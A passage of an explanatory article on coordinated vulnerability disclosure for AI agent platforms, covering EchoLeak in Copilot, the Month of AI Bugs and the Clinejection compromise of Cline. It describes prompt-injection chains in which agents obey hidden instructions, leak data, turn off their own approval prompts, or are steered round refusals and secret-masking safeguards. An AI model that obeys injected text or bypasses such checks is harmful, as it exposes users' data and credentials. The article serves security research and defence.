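# Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities in AI agent platforms: withholding exploit code and timing its release

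## How flaws in AI agent platforms are reported, fixed and published

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way of handling software vulnerabilities. The person who finds a vulnerability first tells the vendor or maintainer privately, then publishes it once a fix exists or a deadline has passed. The two sides may agree on the deadline, or the finder may announce one. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers had to work out how well this practice suits AI agent platforms, which let an AI model use tools to take actions such as running commands, reading files or sending messages. These platforms include finished products, such as the assistant inside an office suite, and frameworks that developers use to build their own agents.

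To be useful, an office assistant needs the user's mail and documents, and a coding agent needs a command line and often the keys to a company's code. The platform therefore holds credentials (passwords, access tokens, open sessions), and the agent acts with them. Whoever takes control of the agent does not need to steal a password, because the agent has already logged in. Where the agent can run commands, a flaw may also give an outsider remote code execution, the ability to run commands of their choice on another person's machine. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the combination that makes data theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a channel through which data can leave. Each is a normal feature of a good assistant, so removing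 one usually makes the assistant less useful.

### Ordinary flaws and prompt injection

Many flaws in agent platforms are ordinary software bugs, such as a service that doesn't check who is calling it or a file path that can reach outside its intended folder. Developers can find the faulty code, correct it, write a test and announce which version is safe.

Prompt injection has no such faulty line. An attacker places text where an AI model will read it, such as in an email, a web page or a comment in a program, and words it so that the model follows it as an instruction. The model receives its owner's instructions and the outside material as one run of text, with nothing that reliably marks which parts it should obey. Adir Gruss, cofounder of the security company Aim Security, says in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) that the basic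 design flaw is that agents process "trusted and untrusted data in the same 'thought process'". He compared such an agent to a person who does everything he reads. A vendor can filter incoming text, limit what the agent may do after reading outside material, or block the routes by which data could leave. These measures make attacks harder, but none guarantees that a newly worded attack will fail. Gruss expects that a lasting fix will require either models that separate instructions from data more clearly or mandatory controls in the applications around them.

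This is one researcher's view, and his company sells guardrails for AI agents, but the evidence from EchoLeak, a flaw his colleagues found in a Microsoft product, supports him. *EchoLeak*, a George Washington University case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack evaded a classifier Microsoft had built to catch injected instructions, then got around a second safeguard that removes links. A vendor can often block a multi-step attack like this by fixing a conventional weakness in one of the later steps, but the model remains just as susceptible to injected instructions.

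Embargoes and disclosure deadlines rely on there being an identifiable point when a flaw is fixed, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a prompt injection flaw has been fixed. A technique that works on one product may also work, with some changes, on others whose vendors never received a report.

### From private report to public advisory

The most detailed public guides to the process come from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which acts as a go-between for finders and vendors. It divides the work into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

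The finder, or a reporter acting for the finder, first writes privately to the vendor. For AI systems, it is often hard to know where to write. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers consulted did not know which reporting channels existed, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and they were less familiar with coordinators such as CERT/CC than software security experts are. The reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only 3 of the 12 systems let the reporter stay anonymous. Scope is another obstacle, particularly for prompt injection. Google's vulnerability programme accepts only three of the four categories of prompt attack that the company distinguishes. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so a person who finds a flaw common to several companies' models has to report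 it to each company separately.

The vendor then has to acknowledge the report, confirm that the flaw is real and rank it against its other work. Some vendors never answer, and others decline the report, as happened in 2026 with flaws in shared agent protocols. The finder can then ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC first tries to verify the report, and may turn down a valid one because the flaw is minor or its own staff lack time. If it accepts the report, it contacts the vendor and sets a publication date, typically 45 days after the first attempt at contact. If the vendor does not respond, CERT/CC sends a reminder and then publishes anyway.

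While the vendor prepares a fix, those who know of the flaw keep it private, a period called the embargo. The reporter can help by confirming that the fix works, and the coordinator can help by bringing in downstream vendors, which ship the faulty component in their own products. This is important for agent frameworks because companies that build on a framework have to release their own updates after its maintainers release theirs. An embargo usually involves more than two parties. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, advance information can go to vendors (including some whose products turn out to be safe), outside experts, sponsors, and operators of critical infrastructure that CERT/CC believes to be at risk.

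Public disclosure begins with an advisory, a notice that identifies the vulnerability, the affected versions and the remedy. It normally includes a CVE, a public identifier for the vulnerability. Many large vendors are authorized to assign CVEs for their own products. If a vendor cannot or will not do so, CERT/CC can assign one to a case it is coordinating. CERT/CC shares a draft of its notice with the vendor and the reporter, usually one to two weeks before publication, so that they are not surprised and can correct mistakes.

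Companies use scanning tools to find machines that need an update. Many of these tools depend on public databases such as the US National Vulnerability Database, which depends largely on CVE identifiers. CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* warns vendors against the "silent fix", an update whose release notes leave out the vulnerability it fixes. Installing updates takes effort, and administrators tend to put it off until someone gives them a reason.

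Technical details and exploit code are published last, if at all. Exploit code is a working program or input that uses the vulnerability, and it is called a proof of concept when someone writes it to demonstrate the flaw. The finder usually has a proof of concept already, because a vendor is more likely to believe a report that includes a demonstration. The decision to publish it is largely the finder's. CERT/CC makes the final decision about what appears on its own site, but it regards the reporter as the owner of the information, free to disclose it at any time.

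### What a finder or vendor can hold back

CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* places every disclosure on a range from telling everyone everything at once to telling no one anything ever. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon found that neither extreme is best for society. The table below lists several levels of detail between them, and each row also withholds everything withheld in the rows above it.

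| Withheld | What the public still learns | What users can do |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit code | The affected component, what is wrong with it, and the remedy | Update, and look for the same mistake in their own software |
| Root cause | Which component is affected and what an attacker could achieve | Update, or switch the component off |
| Affected component | That a product has a flaw, how serious it is, and which version repairs it | Update, with little basis for judging the urgency |
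| Existence of the flaw | Nothing | Nothing |

Withholding exploit code harms ordinary users the least, since they can install an update without it. It does hinder some defenders, such as security teams that may want to test whether their own systems are vulnerable or write rules to detect the attack. Withholding the root cause also affects developers of similar products, who could have used it to check their own code. CERT/CC offers a practical test for how little detail a notice can include. Disclosure is meant to make someone act, usually the people who run the software, so a notice fails if it is too vague to do that.

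Keeping a flaw's existence secret is the hardest level to justify, though CERT/CC accepts it in some cases. If exploitation could endanger lives or cause severe social and economic harm, it may be prudent to withhold a report indefinitely, until most vulnerable systems are fixed or no longer in use. CERT/CC calls this decision provisional, and it holds only while there is no sign that attackers know of the flaw. A vendor can also admit that a flaw exists without giving details.

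Withholding exploit details stops only attackers who depend on the publication to get them. Someone else may find the same flaw independently (rediscovery), and once a fix is released, a skilled attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software to work out what changed.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, went through these stages in order. Copilot is the AI assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. Researchers at Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, spent about three months working out how it functions, and in January 2025 they found that an attacker could extract a company's data by sending one of its employees an email. The email looked innocent but contained hidden instructions for Copilot. Copilot read them while going through the user's mail, followed them, collected internal data for the attacker,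 and concealed where the instructions had come from. Aim called this a "zero-click" attack because the user did not have to click on anything. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a short Q&A for customers, the attack could reach anything in the model's context, the material the model is working with at a given moment, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched.

Aim reported the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center in January. Microsoft reserved the number CVE-2025-32711 on 9 April, according to the CVE record reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). It attempted a first fix that month, then found further security problems around the flaw in May. Information Security Buzz also dates the final repair to May. Gruss counted five months in total, which he told Goldman was "on the (very) high side". He attributed part of the delay to the vulnerability's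 novelty, because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Aim withheld its research until Microsoft had finished, and both companies went public on 11 June 2025. Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the National Vulnerability Database lists it as 7.5.

For about five months, the embargo kept the flaw's existence secret from everyone outside the two companies except the journalist at *Fortune* to whom Aim gave the story in advance. Microsoft reported that no customers were affected. Three days after publication, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none", which in its scheme means no known attacks and no public proof of concept. This is consistent with secrecy having protected Copilot's users, but the record would look the same if no attacker had ever tried to find or exploit the flaw. The comparison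 with CERT/CC's default of 45 days is more informative. Counted from a report in January, that period would have ended between mid-February and mid-March, before Microsoft had attempted any repair.

Secrecy also had a drawback, although nobody seems to have been hurt. Aim Labs points out that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore email from outside, or use labels that restrict what happens to sensitive data. A customer told in February that a serious flaw existed, even without details, might have taken one of these precautions. Goldman's account mentions no earlier warning to makers of similar agents either. Gruss worried that the same weakness could affect Salesforce's Agentforce and agents that use MCP (the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI assistants to other applications), and he hoped that publication would make other vendors "wake up". The delay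 seems to have been the right choice for Copilot's users, but it is much less clear that it was right for users of other agents.

### Hosted and self-installed platforms

Microsoft could fix the flaw for every customer by itself because Copilot is hosted on Microsoft's servers. The CVE record carries the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" and gives no version number, because customers have no version to check. In a press release on Business Wire, Aim describes EchoLeak as the first AI vulnerability for which Microsoft issued a "no-action CVE", meaning one that requires nothing from customers. Such a CVE cannot speed up anyone's update, but it adds to the public history of repaired flaws and lets researchers study their causes. CERT/CC counts both among the reasons for publishing.

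A self-installed platform runs on users' own machines, so releasing a fix starts another waiting period. Each user has to learn of the update, decide that it is worth the trouble, perhaps test it, and install it. The time between a fix's release and its installation is called the patch gap. It varies from user to user and may never end for an agent that somebody set up for an experiment and then forgot. Meanwhile, attackers can read the advisory as soon as it appears. They can also study the fix itself, which is easiest when the platform is open source because anyone can see each change to the code.

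Publishing exploit code is riskier for self-installed agents than for hosted services. Once a hosted vendor has fully fixed a flaw, attackers can't use the code against that service, though it may still help them attack similar products. If exploit code for a self-installed agent is published on the day of the fix, attackers can use it while most installations are still vulnerable. The finder can shorten that exposure by waiting a few weeks, provided that users update in the meantime and no attacker has worked out the exploit independently.

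The difference does not make hosted platforms safer overall, because their customers depend entirely on how quickly the vendor fixes a flaw. With EchoLeak, customers were exposed for about five months before the repair was complete. Users of an open-source agent can at least switch off a component or change the code on the day of the warning.

### How the deadlines came about

The custom of giving vendors a fixed period before publication grew out of a dispute over full disclosure, which means publishing a vulnerability without waiting for the vendor. Around 2000, its supporters posted their findings to public mailing lists, often with exploit code. The term then covered both when to publish and how much, although a finder can decide these separately. Publishing complete details with exploit code, whatever the date, is better called full release. Government Technology's *CERT Crafts New Policy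 for Publishing Software Flaws* records the positions of the time. Elias Levy of SecurityFocus, a company that would post exploits while still trying to reach the vendor, argued that many vendors dismissed a flaw as "merely a theoretical problem" until somebody wrote an exploit. CERT/CC refused to publish exploits, arguing that they help few people and that attackers use them to harm many more. It also needed to repair its reputation, because many suspected it of telling only the vendor about flaws. In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Shawn Hernan (2000) announced on the mailing list Bugtraq that from 9 October 2000 CERT/CC would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for unusual cases. Allan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". Despite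 such criticism, the rule remains almost unchanged in wording. CERT/CC argues that large organisations already find 45 days tough and that a shorter period would not realistically help.

Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for vulnerabilities in widely used software, made a longer disclosure deadline famous. From 2014 it gave vendors 90 days, then published with or without a fix. Such a deadline puts pressure on the vendor because the finder can publish without the vendor's consent. At first the details could appear as soon as the fix did, which left users little time to install it. In 2021 Project Zero adopted the schedule known as 90+30. If a vendor releases a fix within the 90 days, the technical details appear 30 days after that release. The extra 30 days allow for the patch gap, so they help users of self-installed platforms much more than users of hosted ones. EchoLeak was reported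 in January, so a 90-day deadline would have expired in April or on 1 May, before Microsoft had completed its repair. Project Zero and Anthropic both announced new deadlines in November 2026.

### Rules in China and the European Union

Finders and vendors mostly decide between themselves when to publish a flaw and what to release, but in China the state regulates both. Under rules in force since 1 September 2021, vendors must report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, and researchers may not publish before the vendor has acted unless the authorities have assessed the case. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, translate the rule on exploit code as a ban on publishing or providing programs and tools "specifically for use in activities that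 endanger cybersecurity" by means of vulnerabilities. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* omits the word "specifically" in its paraphrase, and Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, treat the rule as a ban on all proof-of-concept code. Under the narrower wording, a demonstration for defenders might be lawful, but a researcher in China would be taking a risk by relying on that. Researchers also may not give undisclosed vulnerabilities to anyone abroad except the vendor, which on its face excludes a foreign coordinator such as CERT/CC. Cary and Del Rosso also traced the reports from the ministry to a database whose partners include an office of China's Ministry of State Security, so an intelligence service can have access to a flaw that is still secret from the public.

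The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report certain vulnerabilities but does not regulate whether finders publish exploit code. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that becomes aware of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. A final report is due no later than 14 days after a corrective measure is available. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents. They send the notifications to a national incident response team and, except in very unusual circumstances, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. The national team passes them on to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold, but may delay doing so on justified security grounds.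 The duties also cover products that were already on the market (Jones Day, 2026). A researcher's private report does not count as exploitation, so it does not by itself require the manufacturer to notify anyone under the Act. Had the rules applied in 2025, EchoLeak alone would not have required a 24-hour warning, because Microsoft knew of no attack that used it.

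## The Month of AI Bugs, August 2025: a finding published every day

EchoLeak involved one finder and one vendor, who went public on the same day. In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed flaws in AI agents, mostly coding assistants, from about a dozen vendors. He had spent months finding the flaws and reporting them privately, and he then published about one a day on his site, Embrace The Red, whether or not the vendor had released a fix.

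Rehberger first had the idea in 2023, when OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT. In Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), he promised "more than 20" posts, and the series' *Wrap Up* lists 29. Of these, 27 concern 15 named products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's coding agent Jules. Of the other two, one covers research agents in general and one demonstrates an "AI virus" he built for research.

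Nearly all the attacks began with prompt injection, usually through a web page, a code comment or a GitHub issue (a report or request attached to a software project, which almost anyone can write on public projects). Rehberger calls what follows an "AI Kill Chain". The injected text turns the agent into a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own authority on an outsider's behalf, and the agent then calls a tool without asking the user. Claude Code and Amazon Q Developer each had a list of commands that they ran without approval, some of which could leak data. GitHub Copilot could edit its own settings to turn off the approval requirement. Vendors can often close gaps like these with an ordinary fix, which is to make the agent ask first.

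### What vendors had fixed by publication day

The first 23 posts cover twelve products. Vendors had fixed the flaws in six of them by the time Rehberger published: Cursor, Amp, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Amazon Q Developer, and an Anthropic server that gives models access to files. He had no confirmed fix for ChatGPT, ChatGPT Codex, Devin, OpenHands, Jules or Windsurf. Ten of the posts describe fixed flaws, and the other thirteen describe flaws that were still open or whose status he could not establish.

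The six cases below, all from 2025 unless marked, show how much the timing and the content varied.

| Product | Reported | Fixed | Published | Demonstration or exploit text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | October 2024 | No confirmed fix | 1 August | Demonstration, with the exact text withheld |
| ChatGPT Codex | 10 June | No; OpenAI closed the report | 2 August | Exploit text |
| OpenHands | 13 March | No | 9 August | Exploit text, in screenshots |
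| Claude Code | 26 May | 6 June | 11 August | Exploit text |
| GitHub Copilot | 29 June | 12 August | 12 August | Demonstration and attack steps |
| Amazon Q Developer (command execution) | 4 July | 17 July | 19 August | Exploit text |

In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) wrote that vendors had failed to fix an "alarming number" of the flaws within 90 or 120 days. This was true of Cognition, which had four months to fix Devin, and All-Hands AI, which had almost five to fix OpenHands, but not of every vendor with an unfixed flaw. Rehberger published the Codex flaw 53 days after reporting it, the three Jules findings after 74 to 84 days, and the first Windsurf findings after about twelve weeks, all before Project Zero's 90-day deadline would have expired.

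According to Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, OpenAI closed the Codex report as "Not Applicable" on the day it arrived, which left little reason to delay publication. The agent's optional list of approved internet domains included one on which anyone could rent a server, so an attacker could use it to control the agent. OpenAI already warned users about giving Codex internet access, which may explain the decision, but a user who chose the approved list would reasonably have thought it safer than the warning implied. Google's response to Rehberger's report of remote control in Jules was less clear. According to *Jules Zombie Agent*, Google classed the
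report as an abuse risk, closed the ticket as something the team was already tracking, and did not answer questions about a fix.

These disagreements over what counts as a vulnerability are common. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), a study of 264 companies, classifies 39% as "restrictive", meaning they reject reports about AI or have no channel for them. Even AWS, Amazon's cloud division, which fixed its flaws quickly, was hard to reach. Rehberger found an email address on the project's GitHub page, and AWS then sent him to a reporting platform where its AI products were out of scope. Adding them to the scope took several more days.

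The makers of OpenHands, Devin and Windsurf all acknowledged Rehberger's reports and then stopped answering. *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta* has the fullest timeline. Rehberger reported the flaw through GitHub's private channel on 13 March and heard nothing for more than two weeks. He then opened a public ticket complaining that nobody was triaging security reports, and someone promised to look at his. He had hoped to present the flaw and its fix at a conference around then, but left it out of his talk because there was no fix. He asked again in June, and in July he warned the company that he would publish in August. Cognition, which makes Devin, promised in its published policy, *Report a Security Vulnerability* (2025), to acknowledge reports within 48 hours. It acknowledged Rehberger's within a few days, but *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* records no reply to his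 later questions about a fix or a coordinated date. *Hijacking Windsurf* describes the same pattern after a report on 30 May.

### Rehberger's reasons, and what he withheld

Rehberger most often argues that users need to know about an open flaw to protect themselves. This mattered for OpenHands, whose official guidance told people running it locally to use a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. In *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*, he points out that the sandbox did not stop one of the data leaks, because the agent's chat window loaded images from outside it. Users who followed the guidance would still have been exposed, and could not have learned this from the vendor.

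He also wanted to put pressure on vendors. On *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), the campaign's own site, he wrote that he was drawing attention to unresponsive companies "to encourage accountability and timely action". He complained that some vendors were adding riskier capabilities while leaving known flaws unfixed. He expected long repair times to become more dangerous as AI made such flaws easier to find. His own work supports the idea that AI can help find them. He gave Claude the list of commands that Claude Code ran without approval, and it picked out the ones that could leak data. He did the same for Amazon Q, using ChatGPT.

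Rehberger explicitly withheld exploit text in one case. *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* explains how an attacker could extract a user's past conversations, and includes a video, but omits the exact wording of the injection. He wrote that he wanted to raise awareness but "not release a full exploit", and would publish the text once OpenAI had fixed the flaw. A capable attacker could probably have written their own injection, since the post identified the weakness and how the data left.

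Rehberger did not apply this rule to the other open flaws. The Codex post has the exploit text in an appendix. The OpenHands and Devin posts show theirs in screenshots, and Willison typed out the OpenHands text in his round-up while the flaws were still open. Rehberger doesn't explain why ChatGPT's users needed this protection and the others didn't. The reason may be that ChatGPT has far more users.

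The omission would have helped more for some flaws than for others. To take remote control of OpenHands, Rehberger used a nearly unchanged version of an attack he had published against another agent in October 2024, so attackers already had the text. When he tried to make OpenHands leak access tokens, the model refused his first attempts, and a safeguard masked secrets in the agent's output. He published ways around both. Those details saved attackers some work, but users did not need them to follow his advice to limit the agent's network access and keep sensitive data away from it.

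They did counter a likely defence from the vendor, though. Five days after the first post, Robert Brennan of OpenHands wrote in *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents* (2025) that the best models "have enough common sense not to do dangerous things", and showed OpenHands refusing two attacks. He conceded that this was a "soft block" and that other wording might get past it, and Rehberger had already shown that it could. But Rehberger could have shown this to All-Hands AI alone, and had sent the company a working exploit in March.

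### Whether publication made vendors act

Most of the fixes came too early for publication to have caused them. Anthropic fixed its flaw eleven days after the report, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, and AWS fixed the command-execution flaw in Amazon Q in thirteen. Sourcegraph fixed one of the flaws in Amp within a few days. Some of these companies may have moved faster because they knew the researcher intended to publish, but they seem likely to have acted anyway.

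The clearest reaction to a post came from All-Hands AI, which replied to Rehberger on 9 August, the day he published, after months of silence. He noted that an email he had sent the day before might have prompted the reply. Brennan's article followed on 14 August and described confirmation prompts, network restrictions and a tool that checks the agent's actions for threats. Rehberger had suggested a simple fix for the image leak, loading images only from trusted sites, but the article did not announce any fix for it.

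Publication led to a public warning about flaws that AWS had already fixed. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* describes how AWS asked Rehberger to wait four weeks so that it could assign a CVE and coordinate the announcement. The day before he published, AWS decided against a CVE because it said the attack "first requires system compromise". Rehberger did not understand this reason, since his demonstration only required a developer to open a file containing hostile text and ask the assistant about it. AWS had also told him that it planned no advisory for a related data leak. The extension had been downloaded more than a million times, and AWS had given people still running old versions no official reason to update.

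AWS changed course on 7 October with a bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), that refers to the Month of AI Bugs by name, lists the affected versions and thanks Rehberger. It also covers Kiro, an AWS code editor that the company had fixed on 1 August and Rehberger wrote about later that month. The bulletin came seven weeks after the Amazon Q posts and had no CVE, but it is hard to imagine AWS publishing it without them. Anthropic's case is similar on a smaller scale. MITRE's record of the Claude Code flaw (2025) shows that the CVE number was reserved on 12 August, the day after Rehberger's post and more than two months after the fix. The delay probably mattered less there because Claude Code updates itself.

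By contrast, Rehberger had been publicising another attack since January 2024, in which the instructions are written in characters that people can't see but models can read. He had reported it to the main model developers, and by his account only OpenAI had dealt with it in the model or its API. A CSO article reposted by CISO2CISO quotes Anthropic's reply that it was "unable to identify any security impact". Makers of individual products had to filter the characters themselves. Sourcegraph and AWS did so, but Jules and Windsurf were still vulnerable when Rehberger published. *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* dates his first report to Google to February 2024, almost eighteen months earlier. Google had accepted it as a valid bug.

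According to Willison, the flaws stayed open because fixing them would have made the tools much less useful. That explanation fits an agent meant to run commands and browse the web unsupervised, but not the image leak, which was present in Devin, OpenHands and Jules and which Rehberger considered easy to fix. *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* shows that Sourcegraph fixed the same weakness quickly, and Amp remained usable. For this flaw at least, the difference seems to be how the companies handled reports.

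An earlier case suggests that a private demonstration can also lead a vendor to fix a flaw. According to the timeline in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory* (2024), Rehberger told OpenAI in May 2024 that an attacker could plant false memories in ChatGPT, and OpenAI closed the ticket as a model safety issue. In June he sent a complete demonstration that used the false memories to steal data continuously, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in September, before he presented it at a conference. The demonstration may have persuaded the company, or the approaching talk may have. The two influences can't be separated in August 2025 either, because Rehberger had no comparison group of vendors that received reports without a publication date. Larger studies of ordinary software provide better evidence on whether disclosure speeds up fixes in general.

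### Exposure and recorded misuse

Publishing an unpatched flaw shows attackers which products to target. Customers of hosted products such as Devin, Jules and Codex can only restrict the agent, keep secrets away from it or stop using it, and those who have never heard of Embrace The Red will do none of these. Rehberger's posts protected the users who read them but may have made other users slightly less safe.

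There is little evidence of actual harm. Brennan wrote on 14 August that OpenHands had "yet to see a real-world attack", but that was only five days after the first post. For GitHub Copilot, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) includes an assessment by CISA, which listed exploitation as "none" on 13 August. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because that rating should also rule out a public proof of concept. Rehberger had published his demonstration the day before, and GCVE's copy of the record tags that post "Exploit".

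Attackers were already interested in coding agents before the series began. In July 2025 someone submitted changes to two public AWS code repositories to plant a prompt in Amazon Q telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. A formatting error stopped the prompt from working, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). That attack used a different route from any of Rehberger's. Microsoft (2026) later observed prompt injection attempts in public repositories, but did not connect them with his posts. None of these records links a successful attack to the series. Some successful attacks might have gone unnoticed, since an agent's owner would see little sign of a password leaking through an ordinary web request.

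Other researchers also found some of the flaws that Rehberger reported. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* credits Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and Ari Marzuk with finding the same flaw, and Microsoft told Rehberger that it was already tracking the problem when he reported it. Elad Beber reported the flaw in Anthropic's file server before Rehberger did. If several well-meaning researchers could find these flaws within a few months of each other, attackers could too, even if the flaws had been kept secret.

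### How vendors have responded since

Rehberger's later work gives little sign of general improvement in how vendors respond. The slides for his December 2025 talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), describe an attack on Anthropic's computer-use agent, in which a web page led the agent to download and run malware. Anthropic had closed the report as "Informative" because its documentation already warned of the risk. He has also described better responses, such as OpenAI's mitigation of an attack he reported on its browsing agent, Operator. Ethiack's *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs*, a first-person account of what appears to be the same attack, reports that OpenAI fixed it within weeks, though its author could not tell what OpenAI had changed.

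AWS has changed the most. In 2026 it issued CVEs for two further flaws affecting Amazon Q and credited the security company Wiz in its advisory. Cursor's experience was more typical of prompt injection. It fixed a leak through its diagram feature in July 2025, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025) records another leak through the same feature in October, affecting versions released after the first fix. Cline, whose product was also in the series, did not answer a later report in 2026.

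Windsurf's flaws also appeared in a Google product. In September 2025, while discussing a separate Windsurf flaw with the vendor, the security firm Tenable (2025) suggested requiring the user's approval before the agent could use its web-reading tool. In October, Tenable twice had to ask the vendor for an update before its planned publication date. Google then released Antigravity, a code editor derived from Windsurf. In *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Rehberger showed that the same tool could leak data there. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, there were five serious vulnerabilities, all previously reported in Windsurf by researchers and still unpatched when Google released Antigravity.

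## Cline, 2026: an unanswered report and a test exploit that an attacker found

No record links a successful attack to the flaws Rehberger published, but someone attacked Cline, an open-source coding agent, while the researcher who had reported a flaw in it was still waiting for the vendor to answer. On 1 January 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan reported that an outsider could take over Cline's releases by opening an issue on its GitHub page. He heard nothing and published his findings on 9 February. On 17 February an unknown person released a tampered version of Cline. The attack had begun twelve days before Khan's post, so publishing before a fix existed did not start it.

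### From an issue title to the publishing credentials

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an automated GitHub job, called a workflow, in which Anthropic's model Claude read each new issue and wrote a first response. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could start this workflow, and that Claude had permission to run commands in it. The workflow put the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt, so a stranger could write a title that gave Claude instructions. Khan tested this on a copy of the repository, and Claude followed the instructions every time.

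Those commands could not publish anything by themselves, because the credentials for releasing Cline belonged to other workflows. But workflows on a project's main branch share a cache, a store of files that they reuse to save time. Cline's nightly release job, which publishes a test version, loaded some of its software components from that cache. An attacker who controlled the triage job could put altered files there, which would copy the publishing credentials when the nightly job loaded them. In November 2025, GitHub had changed how it clears full caches, which cut the time needed to replace the cached files to minutes.

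The nightly credentials also worked for production releases. Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, the two stores that carry Cline's editor extension, issue credentials per publisher, not per extension. On npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, Cline used one package for the nightly and production versions of its command-line tool. The company had recently celebrated 5 million installations, and many editors install extension updates automatically.

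Prompt injection was only the first step in the attack. Cline could quickly make a hostile title harmless with ordinary changes, such as removing Claude's permission to run commands or keeping the shared cache out of release jobs.

### Thirty-nine days without an answer

In his post, Khan listed every attempt he made to reach the company. The table combines his list with Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) and a forensic timeline by the security researcher Michael Bargury, published as *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). Times are in UTC.

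| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and emails Cline's security address |
| 2 January | Khan's test issues are visible in a public copy of Cline's repository |
| 8 January | Khan emails a Cline developer, after another researcher raised the matter on Discord |
| 18 January | Khan sends a direct message to Cline's chief executive on X |
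| 28 January, 03:51 | An unknown account opens an issue containing a prompt injection on Cline's real repository |
| 31 January to 3 February | Several nightly release jobs fail in a suspicious way |
| 7 February | Khan's last email brings only an automatic ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; about 30 minutes later Cline removes the vulnerable workflows, and it starts replacing credentials |
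| 10 February | Cline replies to Khan for the first time; an anonymous person tells him they hold working credentials |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced every publishing credential |
| 17 February, 11:26 | Someone publishes the tampered cline@2.3.0 on npm |
| 17 February, 19:23 | Cline releases a clean version, 2.4.0 |

### When the attacker acted

Early accounts placed the exploitation after Khan's post. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the exploitation, by an unknown actor, to eight days after the disclosure, when the tampered release appeared. Bargury wondered at first whether this was "full disclosure gone wrong". He then searched GH Archive, a record of public activity on GitHub, and recovered the deleted issue of 28 January. Whoever opened it had closed it five minutes later and changed its title to "user error",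 then opened and closed more test issues over the next three days.

The nightly jobs failed just after that. Khan recognised signs of Cacheract, a tool for attacking GitHub caches that he had written and published. He concluded that somebody had altered Cline's cache, perhaps with his tool. The timing of the repair also makes a theft after the post unlikely. The nightly job ran at about 2 a.m. UTC, and Cline removed the vulnerability about half an hour after the post. A reader of the post would have had to plant the files within that half hour, and the job would have had to load them before Cline stopped it from using the cache.

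The attacker apparently learned the technique from Khan's public copy of Cline's repository, not from his post. Khan had made the copy so that he could test without touching the real repository, and anyone could read the issues in which he tried out his injections. In his first note on the case, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, Bargury wrote that the attacker's title was worded exactly like Khan's proof of concept. Both used the same made-up name for a software package. Khan confirmed to Bargury that the copy had been public "until recently". He later added an update to his post, quoted in Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, saying that a different actor had found the proof of concept in the copy and used it to obtain Cline's credentials. He also stressed in the update that he did no "overt testing" on Cline's own repository,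 a line preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*.

Nobody has shown how the attacker came across the copy, though Bargury thinks they were probably watching Khan's activity on GitHub. Nobody has published direct evidence, either, that the owner of the January account also released the tampered version three weeks later. The account is gone, and Bargury could not recover the files it used. He is still confident that the same person was responsible for the January activity and the release, and believes that person was a bug hunter, not a criminal. The account had just probed a repository that New Relic had set up for bug hunters, and the tampered release did very little.

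### The token that stayed active

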